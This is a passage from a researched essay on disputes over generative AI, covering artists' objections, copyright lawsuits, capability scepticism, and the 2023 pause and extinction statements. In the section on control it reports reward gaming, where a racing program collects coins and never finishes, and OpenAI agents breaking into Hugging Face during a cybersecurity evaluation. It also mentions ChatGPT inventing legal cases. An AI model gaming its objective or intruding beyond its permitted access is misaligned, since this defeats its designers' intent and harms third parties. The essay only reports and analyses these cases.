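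*Foregrounding Artist Opinions* (Lovato, Zimmerman, Smith and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 459 artists and found that a majority thought AI companies should disclose which art they train on and should not own what their models produce. In a 2023 Authors Guild survey of more than 1,700 American writers, 90 per cent said companies should pay authors for using their books in training. People can object to companies using their work without consent even if they have not lost a commission, just as a homeowner can object to a trespasser who does no damage.

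The loss of meaning is harder to measure, and the best evidence comes from interviews. In *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), queer artists said generative AI cuts art off from the people who make it. One compared training on other people's pictures to "tracing", which fan artists condemn when someone copies a drawing without credit or permission. They thought a model trained on a "consensual dataset" would be more ethical. Another agreed that asking for consent would help a lot, but permission and payment would not have settled the matter for her, because she worried that people would use the model to make images that demean others.

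Some artists refuse to use generative AI at all. In *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026), 85 per cent of 378 visual artists said they never used it in their work. But the researchers recruited them with flyers at an artists' convention and through artists they trusted, and did not pay them, so people with strong feelings were probably more likely to reply. The surveys by the Society of Authors and the Authors Guild have a similar weakness, since both organisations were campaigning on the issue. Together the surveys show that all three complaints were common among artists who chose to answer, but not what share of all artists held them.

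### The case against the artists

A less flattering account is that opponents were protecting what economists call rents, income that people earn only because something keeps competitors out. The AMPTP made a similar charge against another of the writers' demands, minimum staffing, which it called a "hiring quota" that would force studios to employ writers they did not need. Similarly, if AI can draft a decent script, a rule that protects writers' fees raises the cost of making television, and viewers may end up paying for it.

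The restrictions could also hurt people who never hired an artist. Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave 453 professionals short writing tasks and let half of them use ChatGPT. Those who used it took about 40 per cent less time, and graders rated their work 18 per cent higher. A shopkeeper benefits if she can make her own leaflet, and in many cases she could not have afforded an illustrator, so no illustrator loses a job.

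AI companies also say they took nothing they had to pay for. American law allows some copying without permission as "fair use". Judges weigh four factors, and the two that have dominated the AI cases are whether the copier used the work for a new, "transformative" purpose and whether the copying harms the market for the original. OpenAI and Microsoft argue that their models learn from books and articles without reproducing them. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that an expert for OpenAI found 24 word-for-word outputs in 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000.

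That figure is evidence against the claim that ChatGPT reproduces articles, but many authors worry instead that a flood of new AI-written books will crowd out their own, which lawyers call market dilution. Kang (2026) describes the dispute in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, though she works for Authors Alliance, which takes a side in it. Authors Alliance calls dilution "ordinary competition". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that if readers prefer AI-assisted romances to Julia Quinn's *Bridgerton* novels, Quinn has no legal right to block those books as long as they don't copy hers.

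Rightsholders reply that the new competitor was trained on their work. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents them, argued in an October brief that training is not transformative and that AI companies could have paid because a market in training licences exists. It also wanted the court to count the use of pirated copies heavily against OpenAI.

Whether the charge of rent-seeking is fair depends on what the artists were asking for. Anyone who wants to keep AI pictures off the market is asking for protection from a competitor. An author who wants payment when a company copies her book is asking for what publishers and film studios routinely pay. American courts have been trying to decide since 2023 whether she is entitled to it when the company copies the book to train a model.

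### The lawsuits in late 2026

The Authors Guild and New York Times suits, the two best-known cases from 2023, are still undecided. In April 2025 they joined about ten others before one judge in Manhattan, Sidney Stein, and the parties have asked him to rule on fair use without a trial. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) lists many of the 56 outside briefs that Stein accepted in November. Twenty-nine support the authors and publishers, 19 support OpenAI and Microsoft, and eight support neither. The writers' and actors' unions filed for the authors, so they are now arguing in court over the training question that the 2023 writers' contract left open. The American Library Association filed for the companies, and *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI can also cite the US government in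 its favour. By late November the parties had finished their briefs and were waiting for a hearing date.

The illustrators will wait longer. The judge in their case has set a hearing for 29 September 2027 but no trial date, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). The artists requested part of the delay.

Other judges have already ruled on fair use, and their reasoning differs:

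- In June 2025 William Alsup found that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that building a library of pirated copies was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) explains.
- The same week Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against thirteen authors, because they had given him no evidence of harm to their market. He added that in most cases training on copyrighted work without permission would probably be illegal, as Contreras (2026) summarises the decision.
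- In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had used material derived from Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a competing search tool. It was the first American appeal decision on AI training and fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*, but the judges stressed that the case was not about generative AI.

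Alsup's ruling led to the largest known copyright recovery. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and a judge gave final approval in July 2026. AP (2026) reported that authors and publishers had claimed about 91 per cent of the books. In *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (Veltman, 2026), some authors said this was small compensation for a large and continuing threat. They had a point, because the money was for piracy, and on Alsup's reasoning a company that buys a copy of each book before training on it would owe the authors nothing more.

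Litigation continued after the settlement. Plaintiffs had filed more than 100 suits against AI companies by June 2026, most of them over copyright (Information is Beautiful, *Who's Suing Whom in AI?*, 2026). Eight more copyright suits followed in November alone (Harfield, *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, 2026).

### Evidence of lost work

Chhabria's ruling made evidence of lost income more important, and the clearest evidence comes from websites where clients hire freelancers. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) compared freelancers on Upwork in occupations that ChatGPT could affect, such as copywriting, with those in other occupations. After ChatGPT's release, the exposed group got about 2 per cent fewer jobs a month and earned about 5 per cent less, and being good at the job did not protect freelancers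 from these losses.

In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) counted the jobs that clients advertised on a large freelance platform. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, advertisements for writing and coding jobs had fallen by 21 per cent relative to jobs that need manual skills. Advertisements for image-making jobs fell by 17 per cent after image generators arrived.

These studies are better evidence than the surveys, because they record what clients did and include freelancers who had no opinion about AI. They support the claims of illustrators and copywriters who said in 2023 that they were losing work. But they cover the early period and short, cheap commissions, which are the easiest to automate, and provide little evidence about novelists or screenwriters. They also miss some lost income, since an artist can keep a client but be paid less. *Tracing Generative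 AI in Digital Art* cites research finding that clients pressed for lower rates when they knew AI had made the work faster, and that freelancers and people early in their careers suffered most.

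## The view that AI was oversold, and the charge of denial

Freelancers lost work to ChatGPT because some clients thought its output was good enough. Another group of critics thought clients, journalists and investors were overrating it. Their view, capability scepticism, was that AI systems can do, or understand, much less than people claim. Several of the best-known sceptics were linguists and cognitive scientists who had argued this since before ChatGPT existed. Opponents said the sceptics were in denial.

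That charge runs together three opinions:

- LLMs do not understand the language they produce.
- There are tasks that LLMs will never do, or never do reliably.
- AI companies exaggerate what their products can do.

Someone can hold any one of these views without the others. A company can exaggerate what a very good product can do, and a program that understands nothing might still pass a bar exam.

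### The octopus

The most careful argument that LLMs do not understand language is in Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), published in 2020. They were writing about earlier language models such as BERT and GPT-2, trained to predict missing words or the next word. They objected to colleagues and reporters who said that these models "understood" language, and they defined their terms so that the claim could be tested.

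They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. They write this relation as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is the communicative intent, or what a speaker uses e to convey. Understanding e means working out i. Training only on text gives a model a vast number of expressions but no intents, so they concluded that it has nothing from which to learn the pairing.

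They illustrated this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. Then it cuts the cable and answers A itself, pretending to be B. A's messages get harder to answer:

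1. A makes small talk. The octopus copes well, because a reply only has to fit what came before.
2. A describes a coconut catapult that she has invented and asks what B thinks of it. The octopus has no idea what a coconut or a rope is, but B used to answer similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so the octopus sends that. A is satisfied, but only because she reads a meaning into the words.
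3. A bear attacks A, who has some sticks and asks how to turn them into a weapon. The octopus cannot connect her words to real sticks or bears, and it has no useful answer.

Bender and Koller put the bear problem to GPT-2. One of its replies advised A to punch the bear and run to the store.

A second thought experiment involves no bear and requires no ingenuity. Suppose engineers train a model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, without showing it what any program does when it runs. Bender and Koller acknowledged that asking this model for a program's output would be unfair. Their point was that the training data lacks the necessary information, and more code of the same kind would not supply it.

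Colleagues replied that GitHub's code includes unit tests, which specify the output code should give for a particular input. Bender and Koller accepted that a model could learn some meaning from these if its developers enabled it to recognise and interpret them, but they counted this as information beyond form. They made a similar allowance for training on photographs paired with text. Their argument therefore strictly applies only to models trained solely to predict text. ChatGPT was already a doubtful case in 2022, because OpenAI had also trained it on people's rankings of its replies. Later models also learned from pictures and the results of running code.

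The octopus story also predicts that the octopus will eventually give itself away because it doesn't know what A means. But it might lack understanding and never get caught. Bender and Koller came close to admitting this when they discussed translation. If a program trained only on separate texts in two languages learned to translate as well as the best systems, they wrote, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They then suggested that accurate translation might not require understanding. A defender could say the same about any task that an LLM masters. No evidence about performance could then count against the claim that LLMs lack understanding, and the claim would no longer help anyone predict what LLMs will fail to do.

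*Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (2024), which offers teaching materials on the counterarguments, suggests that many students of the subject know the argument but have probably not examined it critically.

Bender and Koller did make one easily checked prediction when they argued that correctly completing the phrase "Three plus five equals" was beyond any pure language model. They had GPT-2 try it five times, and it gave four wrong numbers and, once, no number. Within three years even Gary Marcus, a leading sceptic, was describing an LLM that appeared to manage two-digit arithmetic.

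### The parrot

The sceptics' most famous phrase, "stochastic parrot", comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* by Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021). "Stochastic" means governed by chance. They applied the phrase to LLMs because, in their view, an LLM stitches together pieces of language according to how likely they are to occur together, "without any reference to meaning".

In 2023 people often used the phrase to dismiss LLMs, but Bender and her colleagues were mostly writing about harm. They complained about the energy that training uses, citing an estimate that one training procedure had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while the average person emits about five tonnes a year. They argued that text from the internet over-represents some groups and their prejudices, and that companies were collecting more of it than anyone could document.

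Bender and her colleagues also explained how a program without understanding could be dangerous. People automatically look for a speaker's intention behind fluent sentences. A person who writes something is responsible for whether it is true, but LLM output can enter a conversation without anyone being responsible for it. In their example, Facebook's translation software turned a Palestinian man's Arabic post saying "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. They expected such errors to be harder to notice in longer, more fluent passages.

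This argument can hold even if LLMs do some things well, because people trust software more as its errors become rarer. If a translation program is right 99 times in 100, its users may stop checking and so miss the one error.

### Chomsky's essay

*The False Promise of ChatGPT* (Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull, 2023) took scepticism to a much larger audience. The New York Times published the essay on 8 March, six days before OpenAI released GPT-4. Noam Chomsky, the world's most famous linguist, wrote it with Ian Roberts, also a linguist, and Jeffrey Watumull, who directed AI work at a technology company.

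They argued that intelligence consists of explaining things, and that machine learning only describes and predicts. Someone who drops an apple can predict that it will fall, or describe the fall afterward. An explanation also covers what would have happened under different conditions, for example that the apple would not have fallen without gravity. They thought programs like ChatGPT could not tell the possible from the impossible, and could learn that the Earth is flat as easily as that it is round.

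Language was their main example. A child works out the grammar of her language from very little evidence, and Chomsky had long explained this by an inborn universal grammar that limits the languages humans can learn. The three wrote that LLMs need enormous amounts of text and learn languages humans cannot learn just as easily as those they can. They conceded that LLMs were useful in some narrow domains, such as computer programming and finding rhymes for light verse, but called the programs' defects "ineradicable" and wrote that machine learning's predictions would "always be superficial and dubious".

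One of their examples was that an LLM might well misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John refuses to talk to people, when it means that nobody can reason with him. In MetaFilter's *Contemporary AIs "differ profoundly from how humans reason"* (2023), a discussion of the essay, a reader typed the sentence into ChatGPT and got the right interpretation. One trial proves little, because ChatGPT can answer differently each time. But Watumull could easily have tried the sentence himself, since the essay includes a long conversation in which he questioned ChatGPT about the ethics of making Mars habitable.

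Chomsky's criticism of LLMs drew a fierce reaction. In *The False Promise of Chomskyism*, Downes (2023) quoted a reply from Scott Aaronson, who compared Chomsky to people who dismissed the World Wide Web in 1993. Bender agreed with Chomsky that LLMs lack understanding, but complained that he dwelt too much on grammar and that innateness was beside the point.

Chomsky then went further in an email to Marcus, calling the flaws a matter of principle and "irremediable". He argued that if LLMs got better at human languages, they would also get better at impossible ones, which would make the flaw more obvious. This is a reasonable objection to treating LLMs as a theory of how humans acquire language, since such a theory should explain why people can't learn impossible languages. Whether LLMs learn both kinds equally well is an empirical question. The essay had also said that LLMs would be bad at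 other things, but that doesn't follow from this objection.

### Marcus and the broken clock

In *Caricaturing Noam Chomsky*, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, defended the conclusion of Chomsky's essay but found its language needlessly inflammatory and its examples anecdotal. He wrote that single examples proved little because ChatGPT was so erratic.

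Marcus's own complaint was about reliability. An LLM's correct answer may come from a similar passage in its training data, so it doesn't show understanding any more than a stopped clock shows that it understands time by being right twice a day. He pointed to Minerva, an LLM trained on a large amount of mathematical text, which seemed to have learned two-digit arithmetic but failed completely at multiplying four-digit numbers. Marcus thought the simplest explanation was that Minerva was matching stored examples, which are more plentiful for small numbers, and had not learned what multiplication is.

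Geoffrey Hinton, who would leave Google within weeks, replied to Marcus on an email list. A former student of Hinton's had asked ChatGPT how many legs are on the rear left side of a cat, and it had said four. Hinton put the same question to a young man with a learning disability, who also said four. The young man got by well, and Hinton asked whether Marcus would really use one such mistake to show that the young man understood nothing.

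Hinton was right that a system can make errors and still have some understanding, and Marcus was right that it can answer correctly without any. A better test is how well it handles many problems unlike those in its training data. Marcus said this too, so his argument, unlike Chomsky's, depends on how well later models perform.

### Useless and dangerous

In his post from the Sydney episode, Aaronson also questioned sceptics who called GPT a defective product without intelligence yet wanted it shut down immediately. He found this harder to follow than opposing GPT because it worked too well, which he thought was consistent. He suspected these sceptics of contempt for ordinary users, and of assuming that experts knew not to trust a glorified autocomplete but everyone else would be fooled, and that this mattered more than any use people got out of it.

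He also worried that if critics called every rude or mistaken chatbot reply a dangerous failure, the public would learn to dismiss their warnings before anything serious happened. He asked whether the harm from chatbots had yet reached even 0.001 per cent of the harm people accept from cars, power saws and toasters.

The sceptics have a good answer to the charge of contradiction. A smoke alarm that fails one time in 20 is a poor alarm, and it is dangerous because the family relies on it. The charge of contempt is also weaker than it seems, since ChatGPT fooled educated people too, including lawyers who filed briefs citing cases it had invented. But Aaronson was right that unreliability is a better reason for warnings, and for keeping LLMs out of particular jobs, than for withdrawing them. People can use an unreliable tool safely when they can easily check its output.

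Similarly, AI can do poor work and still take people's jobs, because a client may accept a worse leaflet if it costs almost nothing.

Bratton called Marcus's changing objections the "Marcus Loop", a name he credited to the AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas. In the loop, the sceptic first says something is impossible, and when it happens, he says it doesn't really count. Then he predicts it will soon fail, and when people adopt it, he says it is bad for society, without ever admitting a mistake. Bratton wrote that since 2015 Marcus had considered deep learning to be six months from exhaustion.

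### Newton's two camps

The quarrel grew heated again in December 2024, when the journalist Casey Newton published *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* in his newsletter, Platformer. He divided critics into those who held that AI "is fake and sucks" and those who held that it is real and dangerous. Newton belonged to the second group and thought the first was giving people false comfort.

As evidence that AI was real, Newton cited ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users, technology companies' plans to spend about $250 billion on AI infrastructure in the following year, and a bank that had halved its customers' losses from scams with the help of AI. The number of users and the planned spending show that many people wanted the product and that investors expected demand to grow, but not that the product was reliable. Newton also admitted that investors sometimes misjudge an entire sector.

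His better argument was that sceptics focused on AI's most basic failures, such as miscounting the letter r in "strawberry", while engineers kept improving what it did best. In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander had described a pattern in which a company releases a model, a sceptic finds simple tasks that it fails and says they require true intelligence, and the next model does them. Newton wrote that GPT-4 had correctly answered all the prompts that Marcus had used to show the failings of earlier models.

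Marcus told Newton that companies might have trained the newer models on his published examples, and that such models often fail when someone changes the details slightly. The next day, in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, he wrote that fixing an example is different from fixing a class of errors, and that LLMs still had no robust grasp of causes, physical objects, other minds or mathematics. He also rejected the choice between calling AI fake and calling it dangerous, arguing that propagandists could exploit a program that can't tell fact from falsehood, and that an army might choose targets with one that makes things up.

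Marcus also had a fair complaint about how Newton portrayed him. Newton associated him with the view that LLMs would soon disappear and that superintelligence might never arrive. Marcus had told Newton by email that human-level AI would come, though it would need new ideas, and he expected LLMs to survive as one tool among many. Newton conceded in the essay that Marcus didn't exactly say AI was fake, but argued that Marcus's work was useful to people who did. That may be true, but Marcus isn't responsible for everything his readers believe.

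Other critics disliked Newton's two camps as much as Marcus did. Benjamin Riley, an educator, counted at least nine kinds of sceptic. Willison (2024) noted the count and found himself among the technical sceptics, who like to test what AI can and can't do. Karpf replied in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate* that AI is real but the hype is manufactured. Disconnect complained in *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences* that people leave critics out of the conversation until a technology's harms are too obvious to ignore. Newton stood by his framing, and Marcus expressed his frustration in *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*.

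Some people did say that AI was useless, and this hurt the sceptics' cause. Willison (2023) warned that such criticism destroys the critic's credibility with anyone who has found the tools useful.

### The predictions of 2023

Several statements from 2023 were specific enough to compare with what had happened by December 2026.

| Statement in 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Aaronson, February: an LLM clever enough to be terrifying would also prove deep theorems, perhaps the Riemann hypothesis and P ≠ NP | A mathematician and an LLM proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026; P versus NP was still open in early December |
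| Chomsky and colleagues, March: an LLM may well misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" | ChatGPT interpreted it correctly in a reader's test that month |
| Chomsky and colleagues, March: the predictions of machine learning will always be superficial and dubious | False in mathematics |
| Marcus, 2023: generative AI, at the valuations of the time, "could come to a fairly swift end" | Investment kept growing, and Anthropic's stock-market flotation in November 2026 was the largest in history |

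Two of these should be judged less strictly. Marcus wrote "could", so he was describing a risk, and a crash may still come. Aaronson gave no date, and he said only that a terrifying model would also be able to prove theorems, not that any model able to prove theorems would be terrifying.

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved it with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) showed how few people had expected this. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. The hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium problems, each with a million-dollar prize, and expert forecasters had put the chance that any more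 of them would be solved by the end of the year at 10 per cent.

The actual proof took more work than in the scenario Aaronson had imagined, where a model proves the hypothesis as easily as ChatGPT writes comic verse. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. He released the result as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day.

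The proof is strong evidence against the claim that an LLM can only repeat what it has read, since nobody had published a proof for Claude to copy. It also answers part of Chomsky's essay, because it establishes that the primes could not behave otherwise, which is the kind of knowledge he said machine learning could never provide. But his demand for explanation still has some force, because mathematicians now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true without yet understanding why. Alpöge tried to produce a version that people could read. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reported that this version passed 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

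### Work that nobody can check

Claude could make any number of mistakes during the search, because Lean would reject a faulty proof. Marcus had long argued for hybrid systems that combine LLMs with other tools, and an LLM with a proof checker is close to what he wanted. The same method works for much of programming, where engineers can test the code by running it. Marcus's complaint still applies to work such as business strategies and history essays, because no program can reliably tell a good one from a bad one.

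In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Williams likewise thought models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

The record therefore refutes the absolute claims about what LLMs could never do, at least where someone can check the answer. It has not refuted the more modest claim that they are unreliable at work nobody can easily check. Marcus had moved towards this view by 2026. In *The growing AI backlash*, he acknowledged "clear value" in coding and some value in a few other areas, such as brainstorming, but still called LLMs unreliable and generative AI a net negative for society.

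His opponents could call this the last step of the Marcus Loop, and it does resemble that step. He had also underestimated how far LLMs would get in mathematics. But he didn't turn to social harm only after losing the argument about ability. By his own account, he had warned the US Senate in 2023 about most of the harms he listed in 2026, which included disinformation, cybercrime and fake pornography.

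### Understanding and exaggeration

Better performance can't refute the claim that LLMs don't understand, if understanding means what Bender and Koller said it means. They could respond to the Riemann proof in two ways without giving up their principle. They could accept the proof and reply that proving theorems, like translating, doesn't require a grasp of communicative intent, but that would give users little guidance about which tasks to trust LLMs with. Or they could say, as they did about unit tests, that a model which learns from a proof checker has learned from more than form, but then their principle would no longer cover the models people are arguing about.

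The criticism that companies exaggerate what AI can do has held up best, and it never depended on AI being weak. In 2020, Bender and Koller objected to Google's statement that BERT could understand the intent behind a search. In May 2026, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) questioned a much grander Google claim in *Did Google’s AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* and called for independent evaluation. Anthropic's announcement about the Riemann hypothesis was grander still, but outsiders could run the proof through a checker. Customers who buy an AI system to write reports or advise patients have no equivalent way to test the company's claims.

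## The view that the danger was real, and the charge of panic or self-interest

Unlike the capability sceptics, another group of critics in the spring of 2023 believed the AI companies' claims and found them frightening. This group included some of the field's most honoured researchers, and they thought the public was right to worry. Their opponents replied that the alarm was a panic, a business strategy, or a distraction from harm that AI was already doing.

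### The two statements

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, organised the pause letter of March 2023. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profit groups. Everyone else first saw it when the institute invited them to sign.

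In its open letter, the Future of Life Institute argued that companies had entered an "out-of-control race" to build systems that even their makers could not understand or reliably control. It asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda, automate every job, develop nonhuman minds that might replace humans, or risk losing control of civilisation. It said that unelected technology executives should not make those decisions. The questions about propaganda and jobs had nothing to do with extinction, which helped the letter attract people with very different worries.

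The institute wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and that covered every major developer. If the companies refused, it wanted governments to impose one. During the pause, companies and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check that developers followed them. The institute also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and legal liability for harm caused by AI. Other AI research could continue, and existing products could stay on the market. The institute cited as a precedent the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had halted risky experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them.

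The early signers included Elon Musk, Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak, Bengio and Russell. Emad Mostaque also signed, although illustrators were suing his company, Stability AI. So did Gary Marcus, who doubted LLMs more than almost anyone. The Decoder's *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio, business leaders and scientists call for AI pause* noted three researchers from Google's DeepMind among the first names, but nobody from OpenAI. The institute admitted that after the letter leaked early, pranksters had added some people's names without their knowledge.

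The Center for AI Safety's statement in May was much shorter. It read in part, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and named pandemics and nuclear war as comparable risks. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quoted a preamble saying that people found it difficult to speak up about the most severe risks and that a short statement might make it easier. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 people signed.

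The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Russell among the signers, along with the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19. He wanted institutions in place before AI caught people off guard in the same way, and he also called for action on present problems such as misinformation.

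A developer that followed the pause letter would have had to stop its most valuable work for six months. The extinction statement contained no demand that would cost anyone money, so an executive's signature on it is weak evidence that he would accept limits on his own company.

### What the signers wanted

For a course project published as *Why They're Worried* (2023), Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked signers of the pause letter why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred signers whose addresses were public. They also emailed nearly every early signer connected with MIT, hoping their own MIT addresses would get more replies. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signers.

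People without time for an interview could fill in one of two forms. The longer one had questions about why they had signed, what they hoped would result and what excited them about AI. On both forms they rated statements from one to five, including some about whether the letter reflected their own thoughts, whether a moratorium was necessary and whether it would happen.

Almost none of them had much hope of a pause when they signed. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who directed research at an AI institute, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signer had not read the whole letter. In a shorter version of the study for Communications of the ACM, Struckman and Kupiec wrote that many of the signers had not advocated a pause and that extinction was not their main concern. But all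 of them thought companies were developing and releasing AI too fast.

These signers wanted to get somebody's attention. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter gave cautious companies some cover. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, hoped to reach regulators, because he did not expect a thousand signatures alone to change anything. Joe Kwon, who worked on making AI behave predictably in new situations, said he would be happy even if the moratorium failed, as long as the public noticed the risks.

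Most of the interviewees mentioned job losses. Vardi expected more and better phishing emails, and Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, feared that criminals would clone people's voices to fake kidnappings. Winfield was angry about the low pay and lack of psychological support for workers in poorer countries who screen disturbing material for technology companies. He also considered the rush to release AI bad engineering, and asked people to imagine a railway run on the motto "Move fast and break things". Only a few interviewees shared the institute's focus on extinction. One was James Koppel, a software researcher, who thought nobody should build powerful AI if it had even a 1 per cent chance of wiping out humanity.

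These 37 people can't represent the tens of thousands who signed. Signers with reservations may have been especially keen to explain themselves, so the study can't be used to estimate what share of all signers feared extinction. But it does show that people signed for different reasons, so it would be unfair for supporters of the letter to treat every signer as agreeing with its account of the danger, or for critics to treat every signer as panicked. Some signed a demand they didn't believe in to get people to discuss problems they did worry about, which was strategic but not selfish.

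### How likely a disaster has to be

Those who did fear extinction mostly worried about control. Engineers train an AI system to score well on an objective, but they do not choose each step it takes and often cannot tell afterwards why it took a particular one. Struckman and Kupiec gave the example of a program told to maximise its score in a racing game. It may drive in circles collecting coins that keep reappearing, and never finish the race.

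Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains programs with rewards, signed both documents. He told Struckman that a designer can't know in advance which behaviour will score best, so the system may do exactly what the designer asked without achieving anything the designer wanted. This is funny in a game, but Rosman feared that people would have only one chance to get it right with a powerful enough system.

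Nobody could say how probable such a disaster was, but the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argued in *Big bang, low bar* that this was no reason to dismiss it. He cited a rule from risk management that the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He thought that a technology that might end the human species should be at least as safe as commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident in ten million flights. Even at those odds, the expected loss would be 800 lives (eight billion people multiplied by the probability).

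Price knew the standard objection, called Pascal's mugging, that if tiny probabilities count, anyone can block anything by imagining a large enough catastrophe. He replied that the probabilities people claimed for an AI catastrophe were far from tiny, and that decision-makers should rely on the expertise of those giving the warning.

That reply is weaker than the rest of his argument. Experts disagreed about AI, and knowing how to build a neural network does not make someone good at forecasting its effects. Price's rule gives governments a strong reason to investigate the risk and prepare for it. Whether they should also halt development depends on the harm a halt would do, for example by delaying medicines, and on whether it would work. Price also had a stake, as a founder of a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk.

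### Baptists and bootleggers

Marc Andreessen, a cofounder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made the best-known case that the alarm was a panic. Andreessen (2023) published *Why AI Will Save the World* a week after the extinction statement. Shin (2023) reported for Fortune in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. He argued that people had panicked about every technology that mattered, from electric lighting to the internet. He allowed that a panic may start from a legitimate concern, but thought it inflates the concern until nobody can deal with it sensibly.

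He then divided the people calling for regulation into "Baptists" and "bootleggers". During American Prohibition, devout Christians supported the ban on alcohol because they believed drink was ruining society, and smugglers made fortunes from the ban. Andreessen's Baptists sincerely expect AI to cause a disaster, while his bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from regulation, because established companies can afford to comply with expensive rules and start-ups may not be able to. He thought the bootleggers usually win. His example was the American banking reform of 2010. Reformers wanted it to rein in the biggest banks, which later grew much larger.

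The economist Bruce Yandle coined the phrase in 1983 in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, where he tried to explain why companies often defended rules that economists considered wasteful. His example was laws that close bars on Sundays, which give the Baptists their closed bars and the bootleggers more customers. But knowing who supports such a law doesn't show whether Sunday drinking does any harm. Andreessen accepted this, writing that impugning people's motives was not enough, and went on to address their arguments.

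His main answer was that AI is code, is not alive, and so can no more want to kill anybody than a toaster can. This misses the argument about control. A racing program has no desires, and it still fails to do what its designers intended. In a more serious example, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The computer scientist Cal Newport, who considers superintelligence a fairy tale, took the attack as a sign of "cyber mayhem" to come rather than of catastrophe. That seems fair, since the attack shows that software can do serious unintended harm without being alive, but not that it could end the human species.

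Andreessen had a better point when he asked what evidence would prove the Baptists wrong. The pause letter's supporters had not named any, and nobody can test a forecast of extinction by waiting for it. But they could test the steps that would lead to it, such as whether more capable systems become harder to control.

By his own reasoning, Andreessen's motives are open to question too. He invests in technology start-ups, so he would lose from the rules he accused larger companies of wanting. His history of panics is also selective. In notes on Andreessen's essay, the scholar Alan Jacobs asked why people who had correctly predicted that a technology would do harm were missing from the archive of mistaken pessimists that Andreessen relied on.

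### The charge of regulatory capture

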